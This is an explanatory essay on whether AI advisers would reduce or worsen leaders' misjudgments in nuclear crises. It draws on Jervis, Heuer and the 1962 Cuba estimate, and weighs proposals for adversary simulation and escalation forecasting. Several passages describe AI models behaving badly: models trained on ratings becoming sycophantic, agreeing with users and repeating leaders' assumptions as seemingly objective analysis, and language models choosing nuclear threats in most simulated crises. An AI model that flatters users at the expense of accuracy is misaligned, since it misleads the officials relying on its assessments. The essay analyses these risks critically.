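# Would AI advisers reduce misperception and groupthink in nuclear crises?

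## How leaders misjudge adversaries in a nuclear crisis, and what an AI adviser is

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives leaders or their staff assessments, objections or recommendations but does not make the decision. Some scholars and officials expect such systems to make leaders less likely to act on false beliefs about an adversary, a long-standing danger in nuclear crises. Critics expect the systems to reproduce their builders' beliefs and make weak judgments look authoritative. This dispute is about advice to human decision-makers, which is a separate question from whether a machine should ever launch a weapon. It draws on older research into misperception in international politics and error in intelligence analysis.

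### Who decides, and how much time they have

In the United States, only the president has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. A small group of advisers, usually the senior officials for defence, diplomacy, intelligence and the armed forces, debates the options with the president. A much larger intelligence staff prepares the material they all read.

Sherman Kent headed the CIA board that drafted national intelligence estimates, the government's formal forecasts of what other states would do. His *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) describes how the board worked in the early 1960s. A major estimate went through eight or more stages of drafting and review before it reached the president, and Kent estimated that a thousand people or more had contributed to it. The senior estimators read only the reports that earlier readers had passed on, so a true report could never reach them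 because its first readers did not believe it.

John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a leader who means to launch before incoming missiles land may have only minutes, while in other cases leaders may deliberate for days or weeks. During a missile warning, leaders most urgently need to know whether the attack is real, and they learn this mostly from radars and satellites. In a crisis lasting days, they need to judge why the adversary has moved, what it fears, and how it would respond to a blockade or a threat. The case for AI advisers mainly concerns these slower crises, when a leader has time to read an assessment and staff have time to contest it.

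### Misperception and its sources

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, set out the main ideas in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which drew on experimental psychology to explain why policymakers misread other states. In a review of the book, *Cognitive and affective constraints on the decisionmaker*, DeLeon (1977) highlighted its claim that policymakers rarely recognise their own preconceptions, let alone how these affect their decisions. Here, misperception means a false belief about another state's intentions, capabilities or likely response. Jervis (1988) used the word a little more broadly in *War and Misperception*, to include miscalculated consequences.

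Wars have followed both when leaders overestimated an enemy's hostility and when they underestimated it. Jervis found it hard to see how the blunders behind earlier wars could cause a nuclear war, because both superpowers knew how destructive it would be. But he saw two ways misperception might still cause one. Leaders could take a step they wrongly believed was safe. Or, late in a deep conflict, they could conclude that war was inevitable and that striking first was the only way to limit the damage.

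An earlier article, Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982–83), traces much of the trouble to people's habit of fitting new information to what they already believe. They then take each reinterpreted event as independent confirmation and grow more confident, although the evidence has not improved. The habit can be reasonable. Jervis quoted the scientist Michael Polanyi, who found the laws of nature contradicted in his laboratory every hour and attributed the contradictions to experimental error. A leader who revised his view of the adversary with every stray report would never have a stable view, but in a crisis he has no rule for deciding which discrepant report to take seriously.

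*Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's CIA textbook *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in its place. In 1977, for example, American analysts had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many of them, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss the evidence because they thought Pretoria had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would be useful. Heuer granted that an analyst with no insight into a foreign government may have nothing else to go on, but it is a mistake to put much confidence in the result.

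Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it or has staked a policy on it. Jervis's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders expected the United States to fight a limited war and then settle. He suspected that they believed this at least partly because they needed to, since the alternative was to accept American demands they found intolerable. Better information may correct a mirror image, but a leader who needs to hold a belief has a reason to ignore evidence against it.

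The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for cases where a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives. Heuer observed that an analyst's colleagues and supervisors are the least likely to challenge the foundations of a report, because they share its assumptions. At least one CIA office therefore sent its drafts to three accomplished analysts from other branches who did not specialize in the subject. Fear can also suppress disagreement. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points to rulers with highly personal control of their states, who surround themselves with loyalists and seldom hear that they are wrong.

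Officials from more recent decades report similar failings. Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023) consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries for *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*. Several gave examples of overconfidence from their own careers, including absolute faith in deterrence and in the ability to control escalation once a conflict had begun.

### The September 1962 estimate

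By September 1962 Soviet arms shipments to Cuba were rising steeply. On 19 September the US intelligence agencies approved a special estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which concluded that Moscow chiefly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The estimate acknowledged that installing medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But it judged that doing so would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would show a far greater willingness to run risks than Moscow had yet displayed. It considered even a submarine base more likely. On 14 October an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the missile sites.

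In his 1964 article, Kent defended this estimate and denied that anyone had neglected evidence. Human observers had supplied more than a thousand scraps of information in the six months before the photographs, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of those should have made the analysts reconsider, but none of them had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, the estimators had inferred Soviet intent. They reasoned that Soviet leaders, who had been cautious in earlier crises, must know how furious Americans were about a communist Cuba and so would not take the risk. Kent insisted that the analysts had tried to see the world through Soviet eyes, which he called the first rule of the trade. He wrote that they had missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".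 He thought the Soviet retreat on 28 October partly vindicated his staff, because it proved that they had read the American mood correctly and Khrushchev had not.

Michael Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique in the CIA's own journal, concluded that the weak point in the analysts' reasoning was their assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. Nothing in Kent's article indicates that anyone tested this assumption. The analysts modelled a Soviet leader as, in Smith's phrase, "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". Khrushchev had calculated that the United States would not act against the missiles once they were operational, and the analysts apparently never considered that he might avoid the danger this way. According to Jervis, American leaders saw no need for great efforts to deter the move because they did not realise that it would not look risky to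 the Soviets.

The drafters read Khrushchev's motive roughly right but misjudged what he would do about it. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, adds that Khrushchev was very worried about losing Cuba to an American invasion, and that the strategic value of the missiles was apparently a secondary motive.

They also had a dissenter in John McCone, the director of the CIA and the country's most senior intelligence officer. On 10 August he had told a special group of the National Security Council that the Soviets would risk putting offensive missiles in Cuba. The day after the estimate appeared, he questioned its conclusion by cable, in an exchange that the State Department published as *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*. He suggested that Moscow might take an unexpected risk to gain a trading position for its disputes elsewhere. McCone was right, but he could not persuade his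 own agency. Kent and the CIA's head of analysis had opposed him, and the estimate stood.

Whether all this was bad analysis depends on the standard. Jervis distinguished judging a perception by whether it later proved true from judging it by how reasonable the inference was at the time. Kent's board clearly fails by the first standard and does better by the second, although leaving an assumption untested counts against it there too. Anyone evaluating an AI adviser faces the same choice of standard and has few cases to work with. Scholars rely on the Cuban crisis because both sides have opened so many of their records, but Messmer and colleagues warn against applying its lessons directly to other states, leaders and arsenals.

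### Three jobs for an AI adviser

Most current proposals involve large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Engineers train such a model on very large amounts of text by making it predict the next fragment of a passage and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the errors. Further training, some of it based on people's ratings of its answers, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Its information about a foreign government comes from the training text and from any documents or search tools its users supply. A user can instruct it to answer as a particular person, search through reports or criticize a plan. The text it produces will be fluent in each case, whether or not the judgment in it is sound.

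The most ambitious job proposed for an AI adviser is playing the adversary. Staff describe a move they are considering, and the model answers as the foreign leader might, based on that leader's record, doctrine and stated fears. The idea is older than AI. Jervis thought one would expect every government to have an office for reconstructing the other side's view of the world, and noted that the British had tried something similar during the Second World War, with some success. Heuer recommended role-playing, but only if people acted the parts in a game with others; he thought merely imagining a foreign leader's thoughts was not enough. Kent scorned the idea, recalling that one intelligence service had staffed a mock Kremlin with its own officers and some former Communists, who soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. His objection applies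 equally to AI versions, such as the simulated foreign leaders the CIA has built for its analysts, because a convincing imitation is useless unless it resembles the particular leader in power.

A model could also read every incoming report and flag those that fit badly with the prevailing view. Heuer held that major intelligence failures usually happen because analysts discount information they already have, and seldom because of failures in collection. He cited Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five failures to foresee a surprise attack, in which the strategic assumption prevailed every time it conflicted with specific reports of enemy preparations. A model that reads everything might help analysts avoid this error, but it cannot find evidence that nobody has collected. By Kent's account, a search before 19 September 1962 would have found nothing that pointed clearly to missiles, and the few later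 reports would have justified only softening the forecast and noting the new uncertainty.

The remaining job is to object to the group's plan. A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against the view a group favours. Heuer valued the practice for exposing hidden assumptions, though he conceded that it had a controversial history in American intelligence. McCone was instead an authentic dissenter, because he believed what he was arguing. His failure in September 1962 suggests that getting a group to act on an objection is harder than supplying one.

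### AI in nuclear command and advisory staffs in late 2026

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He thought AI would almost certainly enter indirectly, through the intelligence, planning and conventional weapons systems that feed nuclear decisions, and noted that US federal agencies were already piloting generative AI tools. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described this indirect entry as under way in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

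Rana Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes American early-warning systems, which already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, with human operators interpreting the results. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and pick out connections that analysts might miss. This is close to searching for overlooked evidence, though it concerns missile threats rather than a leader's beliefs about an adversary.

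Official pledges focus on keeping humans in control. In a 2022 United Nations working paper, which Shanahan quotes, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making but would keep AI subordinate to human authority. Shanahan also notes that the State Department's draft declaration on military AI contained a commitment much like the 2022 one, but that the department dropped it from the published version, which does not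 mention nuclear weapons.

None of these commitments rules out an AI adviser. A president who reads a machine's assessment and then decides has complied with the 2024 agreement. The 2022 wording also covers informing a decision, but it requires human involvement at that stage and does not exclude machines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers the debate over human control inadequate here, because it is unclear what meaningful control amounts to when the people deciding rely on AI-generated assessments.

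There appears to be no public record of an AI adviser taking part in a head of state's nuclear deliberations. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since governments guard such deliberations closely and release the records late. The CIA classified even Kent's article, which looked back on a forecast from two years earlier, as Secret.

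## The case that AI advisers would correct leaders' errors

In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (2024), the political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that a machine's detachment could help leaders work out why an adversary is behaving threateningly, understand its fears and respond with restraint. They reject letting AI operate nuclear command and control.

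### Recognising an adversary's fear

In a security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself, a rival reads them as preparations for attack, and the rival's own precautions then seem to confirm the first state's suspicions. Holmes and Wheeler want leaders to show "security dilemma sensibility", which means staying open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and recognising that their own actions may have contributed to that fear. They define the term in a policy brief published in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), a collection from a project funded by the Australian government.

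In the September 1962 estimate on Cuba, analysts recognized that Moscow feared for Castro's government, but not how much the Soviets might risk because of that fear.

Holmes and Wheeler suggest that AI could search large amounts of historical and current data for patterns that human analysts might miss. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press release about their article, an unemotional perspective could also help decision-makers decipher multiple motives. In the Cuban case, the Soviet Union could have sent missiles to protect Castro, to improve its strategic position or, as McCone suggested, to gain something to trade elsewhere. Staff could ask a model to keep all three explanations open, work out what each implies and compare incoming reports with them. For instance, an American promise not to invade should have mattered a great deal to Khrushchev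 if he mainly feared an invasion, but little if he mainly wanted more missiles within range of American cities. Kennedy made such a promise and secretly undertook to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles.

AI cannot experience fear or trust, a limitation acknowledged in the press release, so Holmes and Wheeler propose a division of labour in which AI analyses data and people contribute emotional understanding and creativity. A leader needs an accurate account of what the opponent fears, and AI does not have to feel that fear to provide one. Holmes and Wheeler also warn that relying too heavily on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, because trust often grows out of face-to-face meetings.

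Holmes and Wheeler support their case with theory and with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer. Able Archer was a 1983 NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet officials may have feared it was cover for a real attack. Thought experiments like these can show where better advice might have mattered, but not that a real system would have given it, because anyone who reconstructs 1962 today already knows which information to take seriously.

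### Exploring how a crisis could escalate

Other advocates focus more on what an adversary would do next. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, traces this idea to a 2018 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND reasoned that by 2040 an AI could advise people on escalation without being directly connected to nuclear launchers. Calabria, who is worried by the prospect, thinks the prediction has largely come true. But Calabria's evidence is that nuclear command systems increasingly use AI for information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity, which falls short of advising on whether to escalate.

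Advocates writing in 2026 also had to address a study in which language models threatened nuclear strikes in almost every war game, reported in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Leo Keay thinks such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, he argues that AI is valuable for mapping the routes a crisis could take, and that forecasting who will use nuclear weapons is the wrong benchmark for it.

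Keay gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly before it chooses. Repeating this hundreds of times under varying conditions produces a spread of outcomes, which an analyst can examine to see which conditions tend to come before nuclear use and where escalation levels off. Keay has studied an imagined war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and a wider one involving Russia in 2035.

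Keay expects specialised models to divide up this work in future. One might map the steps of escalation, another might estimate military effectiveness, and others might model the adversary's perceptions or look for ways to end the war. Together they would resemble a national security staff, but could examine millions of scenarios instead of a handful.

Keay most wants to correct overconfidence in a simple story about how a war will go. Japan's leaders had such a story in 1941, when they were counting on a short war. A map of the pathways the war could take could have shown them a long war as well. But if Jervis was right that they needed to believe in the short war, they might not have taken the long one seriously.

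Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, does want predictions. Robert Peters runs a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, and insists that humans must never give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. But American planners fighting China might want to hit strategic targets with conventional weapons, and they would need to judge how far they could go without provoking a nuclear response. Peters proposes a model that would combine several things:

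- a representation of Chinese decision-making, with profiles of individual leaders
- China's assumed objectives, and how much each side believes it has at stake
- the forces that each side currently has

Peters imagines asking this model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The hypothetical answer is a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A planner who had assumed that a conventional attack would stay conventional might reconsider after seeing a combined 12% chance of a nuclear response. Peters would also use the model after a Chinese nuclear first strike, to compare the American responses most likely to end the war with those most likely to bring on a full-scale exchange.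 In each case, commanders would treat the result as one input among others.

Keay and Peters therefore disagree about what an AI adviser is for, but the difference is easy to miss in practice because Keay's simulations also produce a distribution of outcomes, which a busy official could easily read as a set of odds. If a model uses nuclear weapons in 10% of its runs, that figure describes the model's behaviour, not the probability of nuclear use in a real crisis. Keay concedes that nuclear theory rests on a few historical crises, some theoretical models and limited war games. A model can recombine this material to find possibilities that people have neglected, but running it more times adds no historical evidence.

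Peters concludes that if AI models can predict an adversary's response better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But it would be very hard to find out whether they can. Suppose the United States bombed the Hainan base and China did not respond with nuclear weapons. Peters's hypothetical model gave that outcome an 88% chance, and another model might have given it 99%. The event would barely help anyone choose between the two models, even though the difference between their forecasts could decide whether a president orders the attack.

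### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for AI advisers comes to something like this:

1. Leaders and their staffs misjudge adversaries in recurring, recognisable ways.
2. An AI adviser has no career to protect, does not get tired and owes no loyalty to the group, so it lacks some of the causes of these errors.
3. It can read more than a staff can, keep several hypotheses open and raise objections at no social cost, so a group that uses it will test its beliefs better.
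4. Leaders with better-tested beliefs make fewer dangerous moves.

All four make factual claims about people or machines, and any of them could turn out to be wrong.

The claim that leaders err in recurring ways has the most support. McDermott considers their biases so common that they challenge the usual assumptions about rationality and strategic stability. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a documented tendency for leaders who are short of time to settle on the first ideas raised. But someone could accept all this and still oppose AI advisers. McDermott expects military uses of AI to make misperception more likely. Also, knowing that a mistake is common doesn't reveal whether a particular president is making it today. Kent's board thought it was guarding against leaders' common mistake of assuming that an adversary thinks as they do.

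An AI adviser lacks at least some human motives, because software has no promotion to lose. This should matter most in the loyalist regimes McDermott describes. Even there, the officials who choose the system, set it up and present its findings still have careers to protect, and they may prefer a system that won't embarrass them. Training can also make a model sycophantic. If it is adjusted to earn good ratings from people, it may learn to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them in what looks like objective analysis. Fatigue and ambition also don't explain every failure. A rested analyst with no career worries could have made the same untested assumption as Kent's board in 1962.

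The claim about testing beliefs depends on three abilities: reading many documents, recognising which ones matter, and keeping several hypotheses open. A language model can read more documents than a staff can, but it may struggle to recognise which ones matter in a nuclear crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that such crises are rare and leave little data to train on. Each also depends heavily on the history of the states involved and on their strategic culture, meaning the beliefs about force, threat and honour that each state has formed over time. A system trained on other kinds of crisis is therefore more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Keeping several hypotheses open is easier, since staff can instruct a model to do it, but the list is only useful if it includes the right hypothesis.

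An AI adviser's ability to raise objections addresses groupthink most directly. A junior official who contradicts the president's closest advisers may not be invited back. Fear of exclusion would not deter a program, and staff can require it to object every time. This would help when people keep their doubts to themselves, but it would have helped less in September 1962, when McCone voiced his. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, and offers this as reassurance about nuclear launches. If that is true, leaders might also resist an AI's attempts to correct their errors, since a correction is advice against their own judgment. Experimenters can at least study how groups respond when a machine disagrees with them.

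The weakest claim is that better-tested beliefs lead to fewer dangerous moves. It holds when a leader exaggerates an opponent's hostility, which is the case Holmes and Wheeler have in mind. But leaders have also underestimated their enemies, and correcting that error could make them more inclined to strike first. Accurate information can also embolden leaders. Peters's planners want to know how far they can push a conventional war, and the accurate answer may be further than they thought. Calabria worries that AI will make leaders overconfident that a first strike could disable an enemy's nuclear forces. If those forces really were vulnerable, a correct assessment would remove one reason for restraint.

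### Flawed human advice as the benchmark

Advocates can accept many of these doubts and still ask what leaders would rely on without AI. Keay considers it risky to refuse to use AI for analysis, too, because governments would then have narrower evidence and fewer examples.

The record of human advice is not especially reassuring. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, almost all of Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba without knowing the extent of the nuclear arsenal the Soviets already had there. An AI adviser could make serious mistakes and still be an improvement on this record.

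Brookings draws the opposite lesson from the Cuban missile crisis, arguing that people facing nuclear war showed a thoughtfulness and compassion that machines might not have had. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous options came up in the frantic early days and were later dropped. AI advice should therefore be compared with what a president and a group of advisers conclude after they have had time to argue. By that standard, human advice in 1962 looks much better, and an AI adviser would have had the most to offer at the start, before the group began to correct itself.

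In another brief in Erskine's collection, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks advises states not to replace humans with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. That is a sensible rule for handing decisions to machines, but an adviser can be useful without being more accurate than the people it advises.

Suppose a group misreads the adversary in 30 crises out of 100. An AI adviser objects in 20 of those 30, but also in 20 of the 70 crises that the group reads correctly. Half of its objections are mistaken, compared with 70% if it objected at random. The group makes fewer errors if it can tell the correct objections from the mistaken ones. If it accepts both kinds equally often, it introduces as many errors as it corrects.

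## The case that AI advisers would repeat and strengthen those errors

Critics doubt that leaders in a nuclear crisis could tell an AI adviser's good advice from its bad advice. They also expect the adviser to make mistakes similar to the leaders' own, so it would make them more confident in a false belief instead of challenging it.

### Ordinary human error, amplified

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on technology and security, argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could help cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. Their main concern is how leaders respond to information. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect known as psychic numbing, so a leader can read an accurate estimate of a million deaths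 and see only a number. Attention is also limited, and saving troops or stopping an attack is easier to picture than the famine that might follow a nuclear war.

AI adds warnings, images and reports faster than people can digest them. In one hypothetical case, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official reads the movement, perhaps wrongly, as a possible sign of preparations. Slovic and Lin (2020) warned that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make decisions about nuclear weapons.

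This is a reason to doubt that better information will produce better decisions. But an AI adviser would not necessarily add to the number of reports, since staff could use one to pick out the few that matter.

In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach (2025) adds that human biases tend to favour hawkish choices. AI would probably magnify these biases by shortening the time for a decision and by de-skilling, in which people lose expertise because they let a machine do their work. If so, the resulting errors would not cancel out over many crises, because most would favour the use of force. The September 1962 estimate doesn't fit this pattern, since the analysts underestimated the risks that Moscow would take. A tool that strengthened their beliefs would have made Washington more complacent about Cuba. Rautenbach concedes that much of what people think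 they know about AI and nuclear risk rests on theory and historical analogy.

### Synthetic foresight

Strategists distinguish forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which explores possible futures to help planners prepare for surprises. Generative AI blurs the two, because a model asked only to explore a crisis can return a detailed, coherent story with a probability attached. One critic calls these imagined futures "synthetic foresight." The fear is that officials will treat them as predictions, and eventually as instructions.

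AI advisers could make extreme escalation seem normal to planners. Human analysts have often been reluctant to predict unlikely disasters, because such forecasts usually turn out wrong. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter thought that reluctance to make bold assertions helped explain why American intelligence failed to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. A model has no reputation to protect, which advocates count as a strength, so it can predict a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity every time staff run it. Planners who have seen that outcome a hundred times may start to plan around it. The model's training text could make this worse. Scholars write far more about escalation than about crises that ended quietly, partly because a war that did not happen is hard to document.

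AI advisers could also present ambiguous acts as hostile, with more certainty than the evidence supports. In one imagined crisis, set in 2029 after a bombing in Kashmir, an Indian AI system reports a 74% chance that Pakistan is preparing to make nuclear threats, based on fuel convoys at night and road closures near missile brigades. A senior analyst objects that the convoys match Pakistan's annual exercises and that the hotlines are still working. But ministers have watched an animation of missile launchers fanning out, and the government raises its alert level.

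Critics cite a real example, Iran's 2025 retaliation against an American base in Qatar, which Iran calibrated to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but the critics speculate that an AI might have classified the attack only as aggression. A current language model with access to records of Iran's previous behaviour might well identify the restraint too, perhaps more readily than a frightened minister.

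Finally, each side's AI-generated scenarios could change how the other side behaves. In an imagined crisis over Taiwan in 2028, an American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. American forces raise their alert level and disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system then estimates a 91% chance of an American strike, China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American estimate rises to 95%.

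That last step is a mistake in reasoning. If China would have mobilised in response to the American alert whether or not it had planned to attack, the mobilisation is not evidence of its original plans, and the estimate should have stayed at 82%. Human analysts can make the same mistake, and much of the danger of a security dilemma comes from it. AI could speed up the cycle and attach precise numbers to it. A better system might allow for the effect of its own side's moves if it were given information about them.

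Both crises are fictional, and language models helped write them. They show how AI advice could worsen a crisis if officials deferred to it in this way, but they are not evidence of how often officials would do so.

### Could vivid simulations narrow a leader's options?

Holmes and Wheeler hope that an AI's detachment will help leaders see an adversary's fear and find room for restraint. But leaders may not experience its output as detached. Although the AI feels no fear, its simulation of missiles crossing a map can frighten a leader, and people under stress may find an outcome more plausible because they can picture it clearly. Waiting another day or sending a private message looks much less dramatic in a simulation. A leader may therefore seriously consider fewer options, even if the model lists more than a human staff would.

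This reply applies best to systems that simulate attacks, and much less to a plain memo that sets out three explanations for an adversary's behaviour, which is closer to what Holmes and Wheeler need. Staff could also require a model to describe a negotiated ending in as much detail as a war, although its training text may contain less about such endings.

Human advisers can narrow the options as well. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes in 1962, without any simulation suggesting them. An AI adviser would do worse only if it kept leaders focused on the most dangerous options for longer than an argument among human advisers would. That could happen if the model produced a new attack scenario every time somebody raised a doubt.

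### Inherited assumptions and missing data

Critics often treat three claims as one: that an AI adviser inherits its makers' assumptions and data gaps, that nobody can check its reasoning in time, and that its polished presentation makes guesses look authoritative. Any of these could be true without the others, and none is enough to show that leaders would be better off without the adviser.

The claim that AI advisers would inherit human errors is the easiest to accept. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) points out that a language model takes on the biases and limitations of its training text. Chatham House adds that there are few nuclear crises to train on and that peacetime data differ from crisis data. A model may learn what an adversary's forces do in an ordinary month and then have to interpret what they do in a crisis.

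An AI adviser may also receive false information during a crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes hypothetical scenarios by Lin in which AI contributes to escalation, partly by contaminating intelligence.

An AI adviser that only repeated what a group already believed would do harm if leaders mistook the repetition for independent support. Suppose a president thinks there is a 60% chance that an adversary is preparing to attack. If a separate source that is right 80% of the time agrees, the president should raise the estimate to about 86%. If the source is a model working from the same reports and assumptions as the president's staff, the estimate should stay at 60%. Jervis described leaders who reinterpreted events to fit their beliefs and then treated those events as independent support. An AI adviser would give leaders another way to make this mistake.

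The danger grows if several offices use the same model. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns that shared models reduce the variety of thinking that allows people to notice what a model has missed. A president could hear the same conclusion from the defence, intelligence and diplomatic staffs without realising it came from one system.

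An AI adviser could also leave leaders worse off by introducing its own errors or by displacing someone better informed. In a study of Russia, Zatsepina (2026) argues that nuclear powers' different understandings of deterrence could increase the risk of misperception once AI is involved. A specialist on Russia might notice when a model had missed such a difference, but only if leaders still consulted one.

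### Reasoning that staff cannot check in time

An advanced model stores all its knowledge as a vast set of numbers, and Lin explains that people who examine these numbers generally cannot turn them into rules they can understand. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Staff can still check its conclusions against the facts if they have them, but Kent's board did not have the facts in September 1962.

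Lin's example is a false alarm in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. The tape supplied the sensor data that a real attack would have produced. Lin thinks an AI combining those data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, giving leaders false confidence. Catching the mistake required someone who could look beyond the data. The computer's task was to detect an attack, but an AI advising on an adversary's intentions would be just as vulnerable if all its information came from the same bad source.

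A formal requirement for human review may not help much. Rautenbach cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that people sometimes took as little as 20 seconds to verify a target. Their account remains largely unverified, and choosing targets differs from advising a head of government.

Human judgment is hard to inspect too, since policymakers rarely recognise their own preconceptions. An AI's opacity would leave leaders worse off only if they acted on a conclusion they could not check when they would otherwise have waited or relied on someone they could question. How likely this is depends on what the AI is used for. Staff can read a neglected report that a model flags, and they can judge its objections to a plan on their merits. But if it gives an 82% chance of attack, they may have nothing to examine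 except the number. Leaders could refuse to act on any conclusion that their staff had not confirmed separately, but they would then lose much of the forecasting that Peters wants from AI.

### Guesses that look like findings

The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an alarming report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

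A newsletter summary of CNN's reporting, Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), adds that the analyst used AI a second time to present the conclusion as a standard intelligence product. Officials called off the operation after someone examined the report more closely. The standard format may have made the claim seem more authoritative than a chatbot's answer would have, though an analyst could also have written a false report without AI.

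Leaders may be especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake. McDermott lists the illusion of validity among the biases that affect their decisions. People with this bias are too confident in a judgment, often because the information behind it forms a coherent story, and language models are very good at producing coherent stories.

Calabria expects the problem to persist as AI improves. A more sophisticated system may make fewer routine errors but mislead people more convincingly. In 2021 the US National Intelligence Council judged that nuclear war would remain unwinnable unless there was a major technological change. Calabria suggests that AI could be that change, because it may help militaries find weaknesses in an adversary's nuclear forces. Leaders may then, in Calabria's view, become too confident that a first strike would succeed.

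Even leaders who trusted an AI adviser so much that they always followed it would make fewer misjudgments than before if it was right more often than their staff. The critics can therefore be right only if the system is less accurate than the staff, or if its apparent certainty makes the remaining misjudgments more dangerous. Suppose a staff working alone misjudges 15 crises out of 100 but admits its doubts, and the leader takes an irreversible step in only one of the 15. An AI adviser reduces the misjudgments to five but sounds so certain that the leader takes such a step in three of them, which is a worse outcome despite the better assessments.

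*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) lists several ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely, but allows that AI's effects may change as people gain knowledge and experience. People may learn how far to trust these systems, but most of their experience will come from routine questions whose answers soon become clear. Success on those questions doesn't show that a model will be reliable in a nuclear crisis, and an official who has watched it answer hundreds of them correctly may trust it too much when a crisis comes.

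## The views that institutions or adversaries matter more than the tool

Some scholars think the effect of AI advisers will depend mostly on the officials who use them, so the same system could help one government and mislead another. Others doubt that any adviser could change much, because adversaries hide their intentions or because leaders trust their own judgment over a machine's. Both groups disagree with the advocates and critics of AI advisers, who expect the technology itself to matter most.

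### A Taiwan crisis with an imaginary adviser

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop they ran at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They asked a group of technology and regional experts how AI might affect American decisions in an imagined crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

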